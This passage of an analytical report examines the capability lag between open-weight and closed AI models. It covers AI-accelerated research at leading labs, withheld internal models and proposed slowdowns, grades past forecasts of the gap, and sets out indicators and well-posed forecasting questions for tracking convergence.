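The strongest reply to Lambert is that the share of work agents can do is rising. OpenAI's figure for unaided two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If $p$ reached 90%, instantaneous agents would make research ten times as fast, while the weaker agents would make it only 3.6 times as fast, so unevenness protects followers only while people still do much of the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year.

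### Can followers use the same tools?

Followers can buy research agents too, but using them heavily is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, four times as much as in mid-August, though OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. A follower with 500 researchers who each used that much on 250 days a year would pay $300 million, almost half of what Z.ai would spend on research and development in a year at its rate in the first half of 2026.

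Open-weight models make this cheaper, since a follower can run them on its own chips. They also give Chinese developers an alternative to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Any of them can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best released model. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes others could copy some of what it does.

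Nobody seems to have measured the acceleration at Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek as METR did at Anthropic. The best evidence that these three labs are also speeding up is that their public models trail the leaders' by only a short time, but that lag doesn't show how far ahead the leaders' unreleased models are.

### Stronger models kept private

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the trend in Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes internal models. Adding the newest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9 times.

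If a developer holds a model back for three months, outsiders don't see 3.5 ECI points of progress at the old pace, or 7 points at twice that pace. The delay between training and release may be longer, perhaps as long as the 114 days that Cloutier and colleagues allowed for Claude Fable 5. If that delay applied today, Kimi K3.1 Pro would trail the leader by nearly seven months, counted from the end of the leader's training, minus the time Moonshot spent on its own testing and release.

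During that delay, the leader can use the new model for research, while followers can't buy access to it or train on its answers. Followers' lag behind the leader's released models could therefore stay level, or even shrink, while their lag behind its unreleased models grew.

Company reports may not promptly reveal how much AI-assisted research is speeding up closed developers' progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. It also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

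### A slowdown that followers don't join

Some leaders of closed developers want AI development to slow down. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on 12 September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. The 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slowdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

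If closed developers slowed to a fraction $q$ of their current pace and followers did not slow, a follower with a lag of $L$ months would catch up in $L/(1-q)$ months. A follower three months behind would catch up in six months if closed developers halved their pace, and in a year if they slowed by a quarter. Catching up would probably take longer than this, because followers rely partly on closed developers' models and discoveries and would have less to copy as they approached the frontier.

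A partial slowdown might also leave the leaders' research largely intact. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI tracked fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Leaders that paused only their largest models could keep improving their methods on smaller ones and pull ahead again when the pause ended. Tadepalli favours limits on research compute, which would make this harder.

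If open-weight developers joined the slowdown and everyone halved their pace, the score gap would stay the same, but the lag would grow from three months to six.

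## How earlier forecasts fared

People have been forecasting the gap between open and closed models since at least 2023, and several of their predictions can now be checked. Each should be judged on both its accuracy and its reasoning, because a forecaster who was right by luck is a poor guide to the next few years.

### The "no moat" memo

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, warned in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead of open models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) of SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the author.

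Sernau predicted that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

The reasoning began with a leak at Meta. The weights of its first Llama model had escaped in early March, and within weeks students and hobbyists were improving them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer may change every number in a model's weight matrices. With LoRA, the developer leaves a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ as it is, trains two thin matrices $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times d$), and adds their product:

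$$W' = W + BA.$$

Low-rank adaptation trains $2dr$ numbers for each $d \times d$ weight matrix instead of $d^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and rank $r = 8$, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An update to a popular model cost around $100, and people could stack one update on another. Sernau concluded that many people improving small models every few days would overtake a company that kept retraining a giant one from scratch.

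Most of the evidence came from chatbot comparisons. Vicuna, a Llama variant that cost $300 to train, reached "parity" with Google's Bard in a test judged by GPT-4, a method Sernau called suspect. In another test, human judges preferred Open Assistant's replies 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%.

The main prediction has not come true. The best open-weight model was still three months behind 43 months after the leak, and customers kept paying for closed models. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026. The memo was even further off about how open models would catch up. Sernau had put most hope in models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Later in 2023, Llama 2 70B scored barely half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests by Cloutier and colleagues, and the open models that eventually caught up were huge ones that Meta and DeepSeek had trained from scratch.

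Some of the memo's other observations held up. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, an early case of distillation. Sernau also expected secrecy to fail as long as researchers kept changing employers. But he called Meta the "one clear winner" because most open developers were building on Llama. By late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 40% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, according to the investor Nathan Benaich in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025).

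### Forecasts that open models would drop out

Sceptics in 2023 saw open developers' dependence on Llama as a weakness, because they would have little to build on if large companies stopped giving such work away. Most of that spring's open models used either Llama or the models and datasets of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Meta did withhold its flagship model in April 2026, but open models stayed about four months behind closed ones because Chinese developers had already taken the lead in open models.

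Others expected rising costs to leave open developers behind. Benaich's annual survey of AI includes forecasts for the coming year, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the grades of all 69 that have come due since 2018. One from 2023, that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, was a miss. The forecast shows how early people expected the costs that were supposed to drive out open developers, though it was not about open models. The cost trend that Cottier and colleagues published in 2024 put the first billion-dollar training runs around the start of 2027. Meanwhile, DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million in chip rental.

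Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho argued more carefully that copying and other spillovers probably couldn't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Followers have not fully caught up so far, but this is a weak test because any lag would be consistent with his argument.

### Zuckerberg's expectations for Llama

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta expected future Llama models "to become the most advanced in the industry", as Time reported that November. They did not. Llama 4, released with open weights in April 2025, disappointed, and a year later Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model.

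Zuckerberg's aim in August 2026 was more modest. His goal, set out in an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), was for American open models, not necessarily Meta's, to "be the best globally". On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model but trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 14 points on the Progress Index.

Zuckerberg based his forecast for Llama on the argument that Meta could afford to give the model away because it didn't sell access to models. That explains why Meta might release a model, but not why the model would be the best. The argument was also a poor guide to Meta's release policy, since Meta still made its money from advertising when it stopped releasing its flagship model openly. Zuckerberg was trying to attract developers to Llama when he made the forecast, so outsiders had good reason to discount it.

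### A gap declared closed in October 2024

Air Street Press (2024), which published Benaich's *State of AI Report 2024* on 10 October 2024, wrote that "the open vs. proprietary gap appears to be no more", and gave Llama 3.1 405B as the reason. This was defensible on familiar tests. Stanford HAI puts closed models' lead in Arena's chat ratings at 0.5% in August 2024.

But OpenAI had released o1-preview four weeks before the report. Air Street Press called o1's early results "stunning" in the same announcement, but used them only to explain how OpenAI had pulled away from its closed competitors. It did not apply the point to open models, none of which was a reasoning model comparable to o1. When Epoch AI compared the full o1 with Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model of the time, o1 led by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on the hardest level of MATH.

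Another warning sign had come from MLE-bench, a new OpenAI benchmark on which Llama 3.1 405B did significantly worse. *The State of AI report 2024 is available* (2024), which is notes on the survey, contrasts this result with the survey's verdict.

Benaich's forecast for the following year was much more accurate than this description of the present. He predicted that an open alternative would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 narrowly did so in January 2025. According to the scores in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 led o1 by less than one percentage point on each of AIME, MATH and SWE-bench Verified, and trailed it on GPQA Diamond.

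At least one forecaster anticipated the new method. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, predicted that letting models think for the equivalent of months instead of minutes would bring "an insane jump in capability". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which scores his predictions, credits him with inferring this from research on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, though people close to the labs had better information than most. He also wanted the labs to guard their secrets as closely as the designs of a stealth bomber. Seven months later, the release of R1 showed how hard it would be to contain such a method.

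### Epoch's one-year lag

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that the best open model lagged closed models by about one year. It compared benchmark scores and training compute for hundreds of models released since 2018. By its measure, Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Time magazine added that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly.

The forecast was right that the gap would shrink, but wrong that the next Llama was the likely cause. The gap shrank because of DeepSeek's R1, which came out less than three months after the forecast and about three months before Llama 4. Raschka puts R1's lag on release at 130 days. The decisive change was a training method that DeepSeek could copy cheaply.

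Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, about a year in 2024 and three months in October 2025, are not comparable, although people sometimes treat them as a trend. The three-month figure is an average going back to January 2023, so it includes most of the period for which the earlier report found a lag of about a year. Much of the apparent fall must therefore come from the change of method.

Results on another benchmark, WeirdML, give the older figure some support. Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not fully match it, and no open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview's release.

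### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, made the most precise forecast in the title of a June 2026 post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*.

Dborin saw a chart on Twitter showing that open-weight models' lag behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been falling since summer 2024. A straight line through the chart reached zero around 3 December, which was then six months away. Dborin joked about how readers should spend the time until then.

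Dborin wrote that, depending on the measure, one could predict that open-weight models would reach parity by Christmas or that they would stay five months behind, with the lag possibly growing. Across 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag had stayed almost completely flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come in coding, while the lag had grown on most other measures.

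No open-weight model reached the frontier on 3 December. Raschka measured the lag that day and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

This is only an approximate test of the line, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin had used the Intelligence Index, whose contents have since changed. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed the leader by 12 points on the October version of the Intelligence Index, so the line was wrong on that index too, though it is unclear by how many days.

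The flat average is harder to score because nobody has published an update across all 18 measures. A lag of 93 days is about two months shorter than Dborin's five-month average, but the comparison also depends on the date used. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, closer to the falling line than to the flat one.

One possible reason for the line's failure is that it turned a single drop into a trend. Using the same index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, fell when R1 came out, and then stayed between 2 and 3.5 months. Suppose, to simplify, that the lag was 10 months for six months and then 3 months for the next 17. The least-squares line through those 23 monthly values is

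$$\hat{L}(t) = 9.06 - 0.353\,t,$$

where $t$ is the number of the month. It reaches zero at $t = 25.7$, less than three months after the last observation, even though the lag has not changed for 17 months. Dborin's data were less tidy than this, but a chart of the lag since R1 alone would have given a much flatter line.

### Lambert's bets so far

Nathan Lambert's April 2026 list of bets for Interconnects covers several causes of the gap, so it can be partly right. The table shows where the bets stood in early December.

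| Bet | What has happened | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Open developers keep pace on established benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release | Right |
| Chinese open-weight developers have trouble raising money, perhaps from late 2026 | DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in two rounds | No sign of it |
| Strong closed models set off new calls to restrict open ones | US officials considered measures, and over 200 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights | Right |
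| Open models do more repetitive, automated work | They processed 56% of tokens on Vercel's service in August | Probably right |
| New ways of funding open models appear | Some developers now charge large hosting companies | Partly right |
| American closed developers draw clearly ahead | The answer depends on the index | Undecided |

Lambert's forecast about funding looks weakest. Lambert expected difficulties "as soon as later this year", so they could still begin in 2027 without contradicting the forecast. But Lambert's reasoning was that only real AI revenue attracts more investment, and DeepSeek's investors, some of them state-backed, were willing to pay for computing power well ahead of revenue. Z.ai's revenue also grew faster than most people expected. DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August and several developers have adopted stricter licences, which suggests some financial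 pressure, but this has not yet stopped them from releasing strong models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* puts models from four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, at the top of its ranking of large open-weight models.

Judging the last bet requires choosing how to measure the gap. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from 30 April, the best open-weight models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60. By early September the gap had fallen to three points. It was 12 points in the October version of the index, but that version used harder tests, so the increase doesn't show that closed developers drew ahead between those dates. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the lag as slightly wider than in October 2025, but the change was within the first estimate's margin of error.

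Lambert also bet that the United States would start regaining ground in the use of open models in early 2027. It is too soon to judge that bet.

### Forecasts graded by their publisher

Public grading makes failed forecasts harder to forget, but the grades still depend on the grader's judgment. State of AI Report graded the ten forecasts in Benaich's 2025 survey, rating two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Both hits concern open or Chinese models, and both grades look generous.

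One forecast was that a Chinese developer would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. The survey's explanation of the forecast, written before the grading, required a lead in broad capability: "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The forecast was graded correct because Kimi K3 came first in July on Arena's ranking for web development, which is one kind of task.

The other forecast counted as a hit was that a major AI lab would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win favour with the US administration. The evidence was releases by Nvidia and the American start-up Poolside, and a commitment to open weights from Reflection, another start-up. But Nvidia had never stopped releasing open models, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra was far from the frontier. Meta would have been a better example of a lab returning, though it kept its most advanced model closed. On a strict reading,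 the survey might have had no hits that year.

### Errors on both sides

Several forecasters extended trends that were too short. Sernau extended about seven weeks of progress, and Cloutier and colleagues relied on two steps to claim that the catch-up time halves in each era. The breakthroughs in reasoning and agents came about 14 months apart, so a shorter series may cover only a breakthrough or only the catch-up period. A longer series can also mislead if one event accounts for most of the change, as in Dborin's trend line.

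The choice of benchmark mattered just as much. Chat votes in 2023, familiar exams in 2024 and gains concentrated in coding in 2026 each made convergence look closer than it did on other measures. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew while Dborin's line was falling.

New training methods have proved forecasts wrong in both directions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contradicted the claim that the gap had closed. DeepSeek then imitated o1 quickly, which made the estimate of a one-year lag out of date. Even a forecaster who knew o1 was coming would have needed to know how cheaply others could copy it.

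People on both sides also drew the wrong conclusions from Meta's release policy. Zuckerberg's supporters expected openness to last because it suited Meta, while sceptics thought open models depended on Meta continuing to release them. Forecasts about open-weight models as a group have been less prone to this mistake than forecasts about one company.

Earlier forecasts can be compared with a simple forecast that the gap will not change. Using Epoch's November 2024 figure of about a year, that forecast would have missed R1's lag by about eight months. Using Epoch's October 2025 figure of three months, it would have been right to within about a month in May 2026, and almost exactly right on 3 December by a different index, Raschka's. Forecasting no change has worked well when no major new method appeared, but a record of little more than a year is too short to show how it would do when one arrives.

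These scores come from a selected sample. Sernau's memo became famous because it leaked from Google and made a startling claim, and people shared Dborin's chart because its line ended at zero. Forecasts that the lag would stay roughly the same are less memorable, right or wrong. Benaich's scorecard reduces this selection problem because it includes misses, and 48% of its 69 graded forecasts were hits. But only a handful of them concern open models, too few to show whether optimists or pessimists about the gap have been more accurate.

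## Which measurements would show convergence or divergence

The lag between open-weight and closed models is slow to reflect a change in trend, because each new open-weight model depends on money and chips that its developer secured months or even years earlier. Compute, spending on reinforcement learning, funding, licences and prices can give forecasters an earlier warning, but any of them can change while the gap stays the same.

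### Indicators that move before capability

| Indicator | Latest reading | Delay before it affects models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of closed to open training compute | About 11 to 1 (GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5) | Roughly a year from budget to model |
| RL spending | No totals; Mercor earned about $560 million from model developers in half a year | 2–3 months |
| Funding of open-weight developers | DeepSeek has raised about $22 billion since June | 3–9 months (Lambert) |
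| Licences of new flagships | Ergo's licence requires contracts from large hosts; Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for 12 days | None for held-back weights; a year or more for lost or gained income |
| Price premium for closed models | The leader cost 1.7 times as much as the best open-weight model in September | A year or more, through revenue |

The reasoning behind each forecast implies a different path for these indicators.

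| Indicator | Gap widens | Gap closes | Models become commodities | Lag lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | Rises | May rise, with little effect | Stops rising as leaders' revenue weakens | Roughly steady |
| RL spending | Leaders pull away | Followers match results for less | Levels off | Leaders jump ahead, followers catch up |
| Funding of open-weight developers | Dries up | Modest sums are enough | Shrinks, as it does for closed developers | Continues |
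| Licences | More flagships stay closed | Stay permissive | Developers give weights away to sell something else | More fees, but developers still publish |
| Price premium | Rises | Falls | Almost disappears | Rises after breakthroughs, falls after open releases |

The compute ratio would be the most useful indicator if open and closed developers disclosed enough to calculate it. Epoch AI estimates that eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each used between 4.0 and $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute. But it gives no estimate for the flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released after GPT-5. The ratio depends on which closed model is used, and rises to 86 to 1 if Grok 4 replaces GPT-5. Company budgets are a more current guide, though they cover much more than training.

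RL spending should affect models soonest. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, both without training a new base model. But comparing RL spending in dollars overstates the leaders' advantage, because followers buy RL environments later at a steep discount, according to Interconnects.

If Lambert's estimate of the delay between funding and results is right, DeepSeek's October funding should start to show in its models between January and July 2027. News about a single sponsor is a less reliable indicator. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Jensen Huang's resignation put Nvidia's money for open models in doubt for only eleven days, until a market fall led President Trump to intervene.

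Licences have changed this year. In Epoch AI's May data, six of the seven Chinese open-weight flagships released since September 2025 with a known licence status had unrestricted weights. By December, Lambert and Brand described revenue-sharing licences as increasingly common, with Nvidia and Thinking Machines as exceptions. The measurement to track for the lag is how long developers hold back the weights.

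Closed models' price premium depends heavily on which models one compares. Tunguz calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2 and the cheapest about 90% cheaper, so GPT-5.2 cost about 1.2 times as much as the median and 10 times as much as the cheapest. The premium can also fall because open-weight developers raise their prices, as DeepSeek did in August, even if the capability gap hasn't changed.

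### Measures of the gap that are hard to game

The most informative tests are private or new, because developers can tune a model to a well-known test. yaroslavvb found DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the shortest lag in that series, while CAISI put it about eight months behind on its own set of tests. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI also found a growing gap between American and Chinese models.

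Amazon published a similar contrast with Ergo in December. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public software tasks) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (independent leaderboard) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

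Both open-weight models beat both closed ones on the first two tests and trailed them by at least 15 points on the others. Even if Amazon's choice of private tasks favoured Ergo, that wouldn't explain why Kimi fell so far behind Opus.

A large score gap doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. Kimi also beat GPT-5.5 on the private tasks, by 58.6 to 55.3. GPT-5.5 came out about six and a half months before Kimi's weights, so Kimi's lag on these tasks was less than six and a half months, unless an older closed model that Amazon didn't test had done better.

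New tests can also show how quickly a gap in scores opens. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its furniture-assembly benchmark rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that average pace, the seven-month lag of open-weight models equals a gap of about 36 percentage points.

The difference between the public and private lags, about four months in 2026, is worth tracking separately. If open-weight developers are really catching up, both lags should shrink. If only the public lag shrinks, they are probably getting better at familiar tests. Faulty hosting can inflate the private lag, but it won't affect the trend if the hosting problems stay about the same.

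The newest measurement of the overall score gap, Mozilla's on 1 September, was five ECI points, compared with Epoch's average of eight for January to May 2026. Mozilla's reading came less than two months after Kimi K3's release, when the gap would be small even if it were only rising and falling in a cycle of breakthrough and imitation.

One check needs no benchmark at all: whether an open-weight model becomes the main tool for knowledge work, which Interconnects doesn't expect.

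### Extending Mozilla's two curves

The length of tasks a model can complete has no natural ceiling, so a shrinking gap on this measure is less likely to come from both sides reaching the maximum score. Mozilla's fit puts open models 4.4 months behind, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

In 4.4 months, closed models' task length multiplies by

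$$2^{4.4/5.5} = 2^{0.8} \approx 1.74,$$

so closed models are 0.8 doublings ahead. Each month they gain another $1/5.5$ of a doubling, while open models gain $1/3.9$. The curves meet after $t$ months, when

$$t\left(\frac{1}{3.9}-\frac{1}{5.5}\right) = 0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{0.8}{0.0746} \approx 10.7.$$

That is late July 2027, counting from 1 September 2026. The next table keeps the starting ratio at 1.74 and changes each doubling time by half a month.

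| Open doubling time | Closed: 5.0 months | Closed: 5.5 months | Closed: 6.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 8.5 months | 7.1 months | 6.3 months |
| 3.9 months | 14.2 months | 10.7 months | 8.9 months |
| 4.4 months | 29.3 months | 17.6 months | 13.2 months |

If the doubling time for open models is 4.4 months instead of 3.9, which is not a large error for such a rough fit, the meeting point moves to February 2028. If, in addition, the doubling time for closed models is 5 months, it moves to early 2029.

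The starting date is uncertain too. Mozilla's example of a closed model that can handle 12-hour tasks is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. If the lag was 4.4 months in February instead of September, the curves meet at the end of December 2026.

The curves also look doubtful when extended in either direction. Extended backwards, they imply that open models lagged by more than nine months in September 2025, when the average lag on Epoch's broader index was about three months. Extended forwards, they imply that open models will complete tasks almost twice as long as closed models can within a year after the curves meet. This is hard to believe, because open-model developers learn partly by copying the leaders.

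By these curves, the lag should have fallen to just over three months by early December, and Raschka measured 93 days then. But Raschka used a different index, and a lag that fluctuates around four months could easily produce the same result. June 2027 will be a better test, because the curves imply a lag of about three weeks by then.

### Writing a question that can be settled

Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score. On the forecasting site Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* about each of several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. No open-weight model matched OpenAI's o1 on 1 January 2025, so "frontier" in this question can't have meant equal to the best closed model.

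A good question specifies an index and its version, since a new version can change the measured gap by itself, as one did in October. It also specifies what happens if the publisher stops updating the index or doesn't score a model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) could include only models with enough public benchmark results to get an ECI score.

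The question also needs a rule for when an open-weight model has matched a closed one. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6 an ECI score of 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8). The intervals overlap even though the scores are more than six points apart. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be equal or higher avoids a dispute over whether overlapping intervals count as a match.

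Even then, people can measure the lag from different closed models. Lambert described Ergo's lag as the age of the closed model it had just surpassed, and named GPT-5.5, which came out 222 days before Ergo's weights. Under Raschka's rule, the comparison is instead with Claude Fable 5 and the lag is 175 days, which is consistent with the six months Lambert quoted.

A single date is easy to check but rewards lucky timing. An average over every day in a six-month period is fairer.

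The answer can depend entirely on how "open" is defined. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so a strict reading of "open-source" would exclude all sixteen. Mozilla's September ranking also has a separate category for models whose developers have promised the weights but not yet published them. The simplest rule is to count a model as open from the day anyone can download its weights, even if its licence restricts commercial use.

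Analysts also need a rule for whether to count limited releases, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, and systems that developers announce but nobody outside can use. Counting them would lengthen the measured lag. Analysts should exclude them when comparing what buyers can get, but include them when comparing which side has the stronger technology, if someone independent can test them.

### Live forecasts

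FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will rank first on a major overall leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with each day tied for first counting as half a day. It gives a 35 to 45% chance that one will take first place at least briefly.

These figures are consistent with each other. FutureSearch says a leading model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, while the question requires 91 days, or 13 weeks. If half of the remaining leads end every seven weeks, about 28% last 13 weeks ($2^{-13/7} \approx 0.28$). Multiplying 28% by 35 to 45% gives 10 to 12%, and the chance of several shorter leads could account for the rest.

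FutureSearch made the forecast in mid-2026, when the best open-weight model was nine points behind on the Intelligence Index. The gap has since been as small as two or three points on that version of the index and as large as 12 on the new version, so it is unclear whether the odds should now be higher or lower.

In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 49% chance that the best open-weight model would score within seven percentage points of the best model overall on the GPQA Diamond test (*Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond*). The question settles at the end of December. One trader warned that the answer would almost always be yes if models mastered the test. The best models have since mastered it, so a yes would now be poor evidence of convergence.

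The Manifold question *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, which is about 2027, has a better design. It measures the time between the release of the best open model and the release of the first closed model with the same capabilities. But it has attracted very little betting, so its price would be weak evidence.

On 2 December, Brand guessed in a discussion with Lambert that Ergo, an American open-weight model, was four to five months behind the closed frontier. That would put it within the four to six months that Lambert gives for Chinese models. Even at six months, Lambert was "cautiously very optimistic" and thought Ergo might mark a lasting change. If the next American open-weight flagships are again eight or nine months behind, Ergo was probably an exception.

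### Questions that would separate the four forecasts

The thresholds below are illustrative, chosen so that each forecast gives a different set of answers.

| Question | Gap widens | Gap closes | Models become commodities | Lag lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the average open-weight lag be on the Progress Index from July to December 2027? | Over 7 months | Under 2 months | Under 2 months | 2–7 months |
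| Will any publicly available model score above 181 on the ECI by 31 December 2027? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Will the top closed model cost more than 1.5 times as much per task as the top open-weight model on 31 December 2027? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What will the average open-weight lag be on private benchmarks from July to December 2027? | Over 12 months | Under 6 months | Under 6 months | 6–12 months |

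All four questions use the download rule for open-weight models and count closed models only if the public can buy access. They should keep using the December 2026 versions of the indexes and name the private benchmarks in advance.

The ECI question distinguishes a plateau from a catch-up. From Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, the usual pace would take the frontier to about 190 by the end of 2027. A score of 181 or less would mean progress had slowed to less than half that pace. Someone who expects models to become commodities without a plateau would answer yes to the ECI question and no to the price question, and their view is consistent with almost any lag.

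Lambert's forecasts combine two of the columns. They would be consistent with a lag that stays between two and seven months on the Progress Index but grows to more than a year on private benchmarks.
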